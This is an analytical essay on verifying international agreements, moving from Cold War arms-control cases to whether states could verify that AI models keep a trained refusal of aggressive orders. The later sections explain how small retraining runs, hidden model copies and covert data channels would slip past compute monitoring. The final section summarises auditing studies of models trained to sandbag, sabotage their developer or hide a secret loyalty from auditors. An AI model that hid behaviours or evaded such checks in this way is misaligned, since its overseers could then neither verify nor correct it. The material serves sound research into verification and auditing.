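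By Nitze's test, however, the United States found the radar in time. Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that radars of this type took five to seven years to build, so the Soviets probably still had at least three years of work to do. The response was much slower. For years the Soviets maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT II limits and speed up a cruise missile programme, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general and did nothing specific about the radar. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance with past agreements was essential for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and his foreign minister admitted the next month that it was a clear violation.

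Russian commentators have since said, according to Koch and colleagues, that Moscow expected the United States to discover the radar quickly and accept it as a minor technical violation. This is the best evidence in the record for the strict view. Brown had assumed that the Soviets would avoid any violation the Americans were likely to catch. If the commentators are right, Soviet planners expected to be caught and went ahead because they thought the Americans would consider the violation insignificant.

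**Soviet biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in March 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union had helped write it, but by 1975 was already expanding its secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this account in March 1980, and in January 1984 Reagan formally accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme.

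The West did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised it privately with Gorbachev in 1990, and British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

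**The 9M729 missile.** The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed missiles of that range on ships and aircraft. It also let each side test such a missile from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence believes that Russia used this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of the banned range, as one would expect from Dewey's point about ambiguity.

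The United States had concerns by 2008, raised them with Russia in 2013 and made them public in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. A year later the Trump administration announced economic measures and research on an American counterpart, and in August 2019 it withdrew from the treaty, some 14 years after development probably began. Russia may have been in violation for less time than that, since the treaty banned flight tests and production but not design work, and the date of the first illegal test is not public.

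This comparison supports Iklé's argument. In all three cases, more time passed between the first detection and the response than between the start of the violation and its detection. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because analysts who suspected a violation still had to find enough evidence to act on. But the United States had firmly concluded by February 1985 that the radar was illegal, and the Soviets did not agree to dismantle it for another four and a half years.

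None of the three came to light through a treaty inspection. Satellites found the radar, and an accident exposed the biological programme, which a defector confirmed. The United States has not said how it first learned of the 9M729, although it later gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies involved. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Even while they were running, they missed 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviets had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The United States learned of them in early 1990, after East Germany announced it was destroying its share.

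### Whether the violations mattered

Defenders of the more tolerant standard reply that most of these violations did not change the military balance. David Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, wrote that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation but would not have been militarily significant for shooting down American missiles. The CIA had concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for early warning and closed the last gap in the Soviet network. Some Pentagon officials thought it was better suited to directing a missile defence. The Soviets never finished it, so neither side could prove its case.

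Hafemeister also examined the six INF violations that a 1993 government report to Congress listed as definite. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers when they should have transported them separately, parked some SS-20s just outside the agreed sites, and for ten days refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. He attributed most of this to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Under the same treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles that could have carried 3,154 warheads. Hafemeister complained that the government had given about twenty times as much space to the violations as to this achievement.

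James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, gave a similar assessment in early 2017, telling the Senate that the 9M729 would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The United States and its allies could already strike Russia from ships and aircraft, and Russia could already strike Europe with other weapons.

The Soviet biological programme is harder to dismiss. The United States had given up its own biological weapons from 1969 onwards and had no good defence against a large attack with plague or smallpox. The programme probably did not give Moscow a usable advantage, but that was because the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Monitoring missed the programme's real size for more than 14 years, and Brown and Nitze had led senators to expect far better detection of a militarily significant violation.

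Krass warned that demanding a response to every violation would produce more false alarms, and the United States did make at least one doubtful accusation. In 1987 Reagan charged the Soviets with a "likely" violation of the treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the subject, recalls that the six agencies involved split three to three. They disagreed about how to convert seismic readings into explosive yields, since the rock under the Soviet test site differed from the rock in Nevada. After American scientists took measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister isn't a neutral witness, since he was on the side that turned out to be right and thought that politics had influenced the original decision.

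Those who would tolerate no violation reply that the main damage can't be measured by counting missiles. Mattis himself told the Senate that the 9M729 violation, if allowed to stand, "could erode the foundations" of present and future arms control agreements. A state that gets away with a small violation learns about how its rival would respond to a large one. The rival may not know until years later that a violation was harmless, and the radar and the biological programme looked more threatening in 1984 than they do now.

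The outcome at Krasnoyarsk gives this answer some support. Koch and colleagues compared the case with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, Iraq's of the United Nations resolutions after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's of its nuclear agreements. Only the Soviet Union backed down peacefully. The Reagan and Bush administrations had insisted for six years that the Soviets dismantle the entire radar, and had refused several compromises. If they had judged the radar by its effect on the military balance, they might well have let it stand. But Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and Koch and colleagues accept that an earlier Soviet government might have held out for longer. Washington had also been flexible enough to sign the INF Treaty during the dispute.

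Together, the cases support Iklé's claim that detection must be backed by a credible response more strongly than they support the claim that a government should treat every violation as intolerable. A state could decide in advance to answer minor violations with minor penalties and keep its strongest response for violations that threaten it.

### When one violation could be decisive

This compromise depends on small violations remaining militarily insignificant. If a single hidden weapon could decide a war, almost any violation would be significant, and the two camps would have little left to disagree about.

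Some researchers think that AI has this property. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they write that a breakout to it "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been useful even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. The world has survived those four countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but they do not expect it to survive one superintelligence built with present methods.

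No inspector can yet tell from a training plan whether the resulting model will be dangerous. The draft therefore limits training computation, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. A cluster of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its reference, cost about $500,000 in 2025. It could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

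Several provisions would meet the objections that Heritage's critics raised against the old treaties. If a state exceeded the limits without permission, the others would presume it was trying to build superintelligence, so they would not have to argue about its intentions or how significant the breach was. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where other states could watch the chips and, if necessary, disable them. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offending project. In theory, this answers Iklé, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

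Even this draft tolerates some undetected activity. Anyone could train a small model without telling the inspectors, and a few hidden chips would not by themselves cause the agreement to fail. The draft differs from SALT II mainly in its safety margin. The ban begins at a level that Scher and colleagues believe is still safe, and monitoring begins at a hundredth of that level. The margin would shrink as researchers found more efficient methods. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years, since 3⁴ is 81. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

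### Building a new system and changing an old one

An anti-aggression commitment forbids a state from making a powerful model willing to do what it used to refuse. The state may already own the model and be entitled to use it. Most of the draft's reasoning is about stopping a state from building a far stronger system, so it applies poorly to this case.

The amounts of computation are the clearest difference. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Suppose that a state retrains a model with a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens of examples in which it obeys aggressive orders. That would be a generous supply of examples. The computation would be

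6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is about one-seventeenth of the level at which the draft's monitoring starts. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would do this much computation in ten to eleven hours. The draft has a separate limit for retraining existing models, but it is 10²³ FLOP, more than 150 times this amount. That limit is meant to stop large gains in ability, and removing a refusal requires no gain in ability.

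Lowering the limits would not solve the problem, because armies and companies constantly retrain models for harmless reasons. An inspector who found a short training run would still have to learn what it had taught the model. Scher and colleagues recognise a version of this difficulty when they write that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they considered the second task less urgent, since models then did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence themselves. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so that assumption was much harder to rely on.

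The draft would also allow lighter inspection of sensitive military and intelligence data centres to protect their secrets. This may be reasonable if the aim is to detect enormous training runs, which need many chips wherever they take place. But a violation of an anti-aggression commitment would matter most in those data centres.

The case for near-zero tolerance also depends on what the model can do. A superintelligence would be a new and perhaps irreversible danger wherever it appeared, whereas a model that stops refusing aggressive orders gains no new abilities. If it drafts plans about as well as a good staff officer, the state could have given the same orders to human officers, and the change doesn't make its rival's submarines easier to find. If the model can already disable a rival's nuclear command system, a few hours of retraining could be as decisive as building a new weapon, and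 would be too small for limits on large training runs to give the rival any warning.

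## The view that AI commitments can be verified through chips, data centres and records

Limits on large training runs would miss a short retraining job, but a rival could ask to check other things. Some researchers argue that the United States and China could learn which models each other's computers are running without either side revealing its secrets. They reason that every model runs on chips, which are physical objects, and that computers can keep records their owner cannot secretly alter.

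The idea has supporters in both China and the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong Ting argues that properly designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

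### Turning a goal into a claim that a rival can check

A rival cannot inspect a goal such as keeping AI out of wars of aggression until someone restates it as facts about particular files and machines. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes three complementary approaches that governments could use. Broadly, the oversight-based approach relies on people examining the developer, the proof-based approach on mathematical evidence about a computation, and the infrastructure-based approach on monitoring the hardware.

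An anti-aggression commitment might become four claims:

1. The state's military computers run only models on an agreed list.
2. Every model on the list refused aggressive tasks when evaluators tested it.
3. Nobody has changed a listed model since its test.
4. The state has no other computers running other models for its forces.

Only the second claim is about how a model behaves. The others are about files and machines, where the case for verification is strongest.

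*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way. For the computing that a state declares, a rival has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the owner says and have the required properties. It also has to confirm that the owner has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres and has no hidden ones. Most of this checking is the same whatever the rule, because the rival must always identify which models, data and code the chips used before it can test them. Baker and colleagues add that a state could verify a technical rule perfectly and still find that the rule does not achieve its purpose.

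Scher and Thiergart (2024) come close to proposing an anti-aggression commitment in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggest that countries could design AI systems to follow agreed principles, "such as refusing to violate international agreements". They thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

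Supporters of verification start with hardware because it is harder to hide than data and algorithms, which a state can copy without leaving a trace. Advanced chips come from a few factories and need buildings, cooling and electricity. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, lists the amount, use and location of computing hardware among the things states could verify now or in the near future.

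### What a state can see from outside

A state can photograph a data centre from orbit without anyone's permission. The pictures show buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Thermal cameras give a rough measure of activity, because a data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat. A big site takes many months to build, so satellites should detect it before it opens. These methods all count as national technical means, and both countries can use them now.

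Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, see a limited but useful role for satellites and intelligence operations, which make it harder for a state to leave a large site off its list of declared data centres. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images lower, as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres. They expect better distributed training methods to let many small sites work together as one large one, and a small site looks much like any other warehouse full of servers.

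A rival can learn more from electricity use if it can put meters inside the data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which inspectors add up the computing the owner has declared and compare it with the total implied by the power readings. A large gap would suggest undeclared work. The sensors could be added to existing chips, but researchers still have to solve several problems, including how to predict how much power a given job should draw.

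Inspectors can learn less from power readings about what work the chips were doing. In one demonstration, an AI model could use measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to classify whether chips were training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state wanted to disguise its work. Temporary access to the owner's code would help, because inspectors could then record the measurements that known jobs produce.

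### Counting chips and asking people

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Inspectors could visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would need a lot of access but no new technology, so inspections could begin as soon as two governments agreed to them.

Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Making this secure would probably require new chips, or a second processor added to existing ones. Both approaches also require control of the supply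 chain to stop smuggling. Harack and colleagues point out another gap, since the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

An inspector inside a data centre can do less than the American inspectors could at the Votkinsk missile plant. A missile can be recognised by sight, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Visits are useful mainly for counting chips, tracing cables and guarding the monitoring equipment.

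Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on what people who work in the data centres know. These three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage, and none of them needs new technology. Whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on them alone.

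The Soviet biological weapons programme gives some reason for caution about relying on insiders to reveal violations, since nobody in its huge workforce revealed its true size until Pasechnik defected. Retraining a model might involve only a handful of engineers, but the officers who then used it would notice that it had stopped refusing.

### Records that the owner cannot quietly change

The most ambitious methods use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If a state sends its rival the hash of a record today and shows the record itself next year, the rival learns nothing about the contents in the meantime but can then confirm that it is the same record.

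Some AI chips already produce evidence of this kind through a feature called confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot look into, then issues a signed statement of what it ran. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried the technique with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, and Lawfare reports that their approach "could be applied at scale today". But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI models in use, found no documentation that Anthropic or OpenAI offered confidential computing to customers. It estimated that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

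A deeper problem between rivals is that the signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip, so either China would have to trust Nvidia or the United States Huawei. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers this hopeless. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two hostile states could both trust. By his account, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

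Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Small devices called network taps sit on the cables connecting each group of AI chips to the outside. They copy all traffic, including requests to a model and its answers, but send out only hashes of it. An optical splitter gives the owner and the rival the same stream of hashes, so the owner can confirm that the tap is leaking nothing else. The owner keeps the original traffic and a list of the jobs it belongs to.

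At any later date, the rival can choose some of the hashes at random. The owner must then feed the matching traffic, along with the model and settings it says it used, into a sealed room inside its own data centre. Three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the hashes and run the job again. They release a result only if they agree. If the traffic is missing or the rerun gives a different answer, an investigation follows. Guards, cameras and sensors must ensure that no data bypasses the taps, so the design depends heavily on physical security.

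A rerun is good evidence only if it gives exactly the same answer. AI chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that Nvidia systems can reproduce their outputs exactly, without slowing down, if they avoid one class of operations and the owner records a few details. These include the exact weights and, with most software, the number of requests the chips processed together. The checks would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however many requests the data centre handled.

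The checking stays cheap because the rival works from samples. If a share *p* of the recorded jobs break the rules and the rival checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of jobs are forbidden, 300 checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 0.1 per cent are forbidden, they need 3,000 checks. The number depends on the share of forbidden jobs, not the size of the data centre. If an army used its declared computers for ordinary work but sent one request in 100,000 to an unrestrained model, its rival would need about 300,000 checks for the same chance. Harack and colleagues raise a similar difficulty, warning that even a small amount of use could be dangerous, so inspectors might have to examine much of what a model does.

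Cankaya replies that a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, while its rival needs to catch it only once. The rival can also recheck old records with better software. Like Warnke's argument about the Soviet planner, this depends on the cheater fearing the response. A mismatch could also come from a stray cosmic ray or a software fault, and Cankaya leaves open how the two governments should tell these from cheating.

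### How much of this exists

Harack and colleagues tried to make their conclusions robust by making worst-case assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given number of chips could do, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover.

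On those assumptions, they judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They thought a crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and a more robust system covering more of them would take one to three years of intense work. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they rated verification "very limited" now and "limited" after five years.

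Their plan for data centres also requires a neutral facility where both sides can run secret checks, and they were not sure anyone could build one. They published these estimates in July 2025. Sixteen months later, Shih and colleagues still described the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing research and testing, so the estimated one to three years may hardly have begun.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. They concluded that each of their six layers of verification could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. Three of the layers are network taps, sensors such as power meters, and security features built into chips. They warned that a determined state could probably get around these three until research made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also wrote that most of the methods they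 reviewed needed years of research, but they were more optimistic about starting early because physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Cankaya wants equipment that a state could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he estimates that one part of this equipment, the taps on a data centre's links to the outside world, would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the site. But engineers have not built the whole system, and he published the design partly to invite experts to find its faults.

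These works agree on much, but they come from a small field. Scher is a co-author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage helped write both that report and the one on six layers. Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for their comments. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among five separate investigations would be, particularly since few of the designs have faced a serious attack.

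### Why retraining barely shows

Baker and colleagues studied only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips working for several months. The retraining job in the earlier example would use 16 chips for ten to eleven hours, or about 170 chip-hours. Even a small job within their scope, with 2,000 chips running for two months, would use 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 17,000 times as many.

A job that small would go unnoticed in the accounts of a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an owner could show compliance by accounting for enough of its chips' time that too little remained for a violation. That works when the violation is a training run that needs millions of chip-hours. But a data centre with 10,000 chips uses 170 chip-hours in about a minute. To rule out a job of that size over a month, the owner would have to account for its chips' time to within about 0.002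 per cent.

Another proposal would limit how much data can flow between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. This would let the chips answer text requests while preventing them from joining a large training run. But a retraining job on 16 chips would fit inside the group and would not need the outside link.

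The table gives a rough judgement of what each method would reveal.

| Method | Training on thousands of chips for months | Retraining on 16 chips for half a day | Changed model running on a declared computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Shows the site | No | No |
| Power meters | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chip tracking | Shows who has enough chips | No, unless chips go missing | No |
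| Inspectors' visits | Shows the hardware | No | No |
| Whistleblowers | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Hashed records and reruns | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, if the sample includes it |

Most of the methods fail to detect retraining for the same reason, that it is too small a computing job. This weakens the case for relying on several layers of verification, because layers give extra protection only when they fail for different reasons. Milburn and Watman's calculation for missiles depended on the same condition.

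Harack and colleagues mention efforts to build models that resist retraining so strongly that changing them takes about as much computing as training a new model of similar size. Early experiments have had some success. If the method worked against a skilled state, a violator would need a large training run to change the model, and its rival would have a good chance of noticing. But an army could not easily correct or improve such a model either.

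### Checking that the approved model is the one running

Since retraining is hard to detect, a rival might do better to look for the retrained model when an army uses it. Evaluators would first test a model and record a hash of its weights, which serves as its fingerprint. Later, the rival would check that the declared military computers were running a model with the same fingerprint. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so the rival could detect it without seeing the weights or understanding what had changed.

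Confidential computing can supply such a fingerprint while a model runs, if both sides trust the chip. Otherwise, the rival can arrange for recorded answers to be recomputed with the approved weights, as in Cankaya's design. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related method for companies that rent a model they are not allowed to inspect. The provider divides the model into blocks and records hashes of the numbers that pass between them. A customer can then recompute one block in protected hardware and check the result against the hashes, which would not match if the provider had substituted another model. The method can also check retraining, so a state might use it to show that an approved update changed the model only in the declared way.

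The owner might also hide a second model on the same machine. Cankaya suggests countering this by filling all the spare memory with random data and then querying the machine about that data. If the owner had kept some of the memory for another model, the machine could not respond quickly enough. Filling the working memory of a whole group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours. Experiments with the technique have only just begun.

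A matching fingerprint shows that the model is the one evaluators tested, but not that the tests were good. The same weights can also behave differently with different instructions or software around them, and Cankaya would have states approve the surrounding software too. He thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because inspectors have to judge what a request was for. In war planning, the purpose may not be clear from the request, as with the plan to destroy an enemy's air defences.

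AI in weapons is even harder to verify. An inspector would probably need physical access to a drone to check the model inside it, and almost anything learned about the drone's design could help an enemy defeat it. The owner could also change the drone's software after the inspection. Harack and colleagues consider hardware that would permanently lock one model into one device, but this would prevent the frequent software updates that armies make. They also suggest, less speculatively, that a drone could display its model's fingerprint even after it was damaged, so that a rival could check the wreckage. The necessary hardware does not seem to exist, and they guess that it would take several years to develop, if it is feasible.

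For military data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest putting computers in containers. Both sides would inspect the containers, and the owner could then move them to a secret location, where the computers would keep producing records. In principle, an army could show that it was following the rules without revealing where its computers were. Harack and colleagues say this idea needs much more study.

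### Copies outside the system

All of these checks apply only to computers that the owner has declared. Harack and colleagues say that their methods for controlling deployed models cannot prove anything about hardware outside the system. A state could run the approved model on every declared machine and keep a retrained copy elsewhere, and its rival would still see a perfect record.

Such a copy would be easy to store. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100 chips, which fit in two servers, have 1.28 terabytes of working memory, enough to hold the model. To find them, the rival would need an almost complete count of the country's advanced chips, including those sold before tracking began.

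Harack and colleagues propose keeping the approved weights in a few guarded places. The equipment could also encrypt them with keys from both sides, so that neither could make a usable copy alone. This might protect a model that the two states placed under control before anyone had copied it. The owner of an existing model has probably made many copies, and inspectors cannot prove that the owner has handed over or destroyed them all. Harack and colleagues conclude that fully governing retraining is nearly impossible if a model's weights have spread widely.

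Sealing the declared data centres would help only partly. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes limiting how much unexplained information can leave a monitored site. Cankaya thinks that engineers could keep secret channels below a few thousand bits per second but could not eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, while a 5,000-word war plan would take about four minutes. The limit would therefore be very effective against the theft of a model, but a state that secretly ran an unrestrained model inside the site might need to smuggle out only the plan.

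Supporters of verification can best reply with an argument similar to Nitze's about hidden missiles. An army that wanted unrestrained AI to analyse its intelligence, direct its supplies and guide thousands of drones would need a great deal of computing. It would have to hide a large number of chips, which tracking and intelligence might reveal, or use its declared computers, where random checks would have a good chance of finding the changed model. Its forces would also have to practise with the AI. Verification could therefore make it hard for an army to rely on forbidden AI throughout its operations, even if it could not exclude every copy. A few dozen hidden chips could still serve a small planning staff, and inspectors would most likely learn of them through an informer or an intercepted message.

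## The view that restraints in software cannot be verified

A state can use chips, power meters and hashed records to learn a good deal about which files a rival's computer has run, but an anti-aggression commitment concerns how a model would respond to an order that nobody has given yet. Sceptics argue that no inspection can establish this, and that even a correct finding could stop being true soon after the inspection. They conclude that states should treat such commitments as confidence-building measures and keep the defences they would want without them.

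### Ten seconds to aim a missile

The United States and Russia made a promise of this kind about nuclear weapons. On January 14, 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their countries would stop aiming long-range missiles at each other by May 30. Their declaration, in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), said that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

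The agreement affected only data in the guidance computers, so nobody had to move or destroy a missile. According to *Mutual Detargeting*, a web page of the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans left three of their four missile types with no target information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needs a constant reference point, so they aimed it at the open ocean.

The Russians set their missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in memory. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that a single order over a computer network could restore the targets of all Russia's silo-based missiles in ten seconds, and that the United States could re-aim its own missiles just as fast. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (1997),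 Waller quotes longer estimates from Russian officers. The head of Russia's rocket forces said most of his missiles would take minutes, and an admiral allowed an hour for submarines at sea. Even an hour would have given the other side little time to respond.

The agreement also did not provide for verification. Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, quotes a letter in which Defense Secretary William Perry conceded that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Such procedures probably would not have helped, because an inspector who read a Russian guidance computer might have seen part of the country's war plan, and his finding could have been out of date ten seconds after he left the silo.

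In one sense, the agreement didn't need verification, because a side that secretly broke it gained only a few seconds or minutes, and neither side had given up any weapons in return. By the American standard, a violation that changes nothing can safely go undetected. An anti-aggression commitment likewise wouldn't need verification if nobody relied on it, but it would as soon as a rival reduced its forces because of it.

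Defenders of detargeting made modest claims for it. When Yeltsin extended the pledge to all NATO countries in May 1997, Clinton's press secretary called it "a confidence-building measure", according to the Minnesota Daily. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports the arguments that detargeting symbolised better relations and that a missile launched by accident would not hit a strategic target. Blair disputed the second argument, saying that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically revert to its main wartime target, whereas an American one would fall into the sea. If he was right, the agreement protected only Russians from accidental launches.

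The United States and China made a similar agreement in June 1998. Ten days later, the Pentagon acknowledged in a briefing quoted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* that nobody had worked out the details. American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had nothing to change.

A trained restraint resembles a missile's target setting, since both are data that the owner can change without any visible sign from outside. Retraining a model takes longer than the ten seconds needed to retarget a missile, which gives a rival slightly more time. But a state that had already retrained a copy would only need to load it. A one-terabyte model loads in less than two minutes from storage that delivers ten gigabytes a second.

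### What auditors find when they test a model

An expert with access to a missile could read its target coordinates, but evaluators have to judge an AI model's restraint mostly from its behaviour. A rival also has to consider that the owner may have trained the model to pass the evaluation.

Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, four teams looked for a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it, and presents a much larger test with 56 models.

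Other researchers have studied different kinds of concealment. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors to find models that deliberately performed below their real ability. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained models to sabotage Anthropic's work. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a secret loyalty to a politician.

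| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Trained to evade auditors? | Access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Underperforming unless given a password | Yes | Conversation and internal activity for 160 person-hours, then 80 more with permission to retrain the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Sabotaging Anthropic | No | About 2,100 automated conversations, with two hours for one researcher to reach a verdict | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |
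| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each model | Yes, not to confess | An AI agent with various tools and ten guesses | Right guess in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, 58% with the best tool |
| Lamerton and Roger | Encouraging extreme acts that favour one politician | Trained to act normally otherwise | Set questions in conversation | No success until auditors knew the politician, then at most 17% of answers |

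Taylor and colleagues' experiment is the most discouraging for verification, because the auditors knew what kind of behaviour to look for. An opposing team had trained two models to underperform and, to confuse the auditors, had given three others that did not underperform odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours the auditors had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin would do on average. Between rival states, each of the three false alarms would have meant accusing a government that was keeping its promise.

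The most effective method in that game was to retrain the suspect model. Training on a single correct example of a task was enough to make an underperforming model show its full ability. Retraining can reveal hidden abilities but not hidden willingness, because enough training on aggressive examples would make any restrained model comply, whether or not its owner had been honest.

The Anthropic auditor succeeded against models that did not try to hide. He also had to read the most suspicious conversations himself, because the automated auditor's summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Evidence against the other two was in the individual conversations but was lost when the system averaged over thousands of them.

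Sheshadri and colleagues' models are closer to what a state might build, as one of the 14 behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs against the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent against the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. But a state's engineers could put far more effort into concealment than these researchers did.

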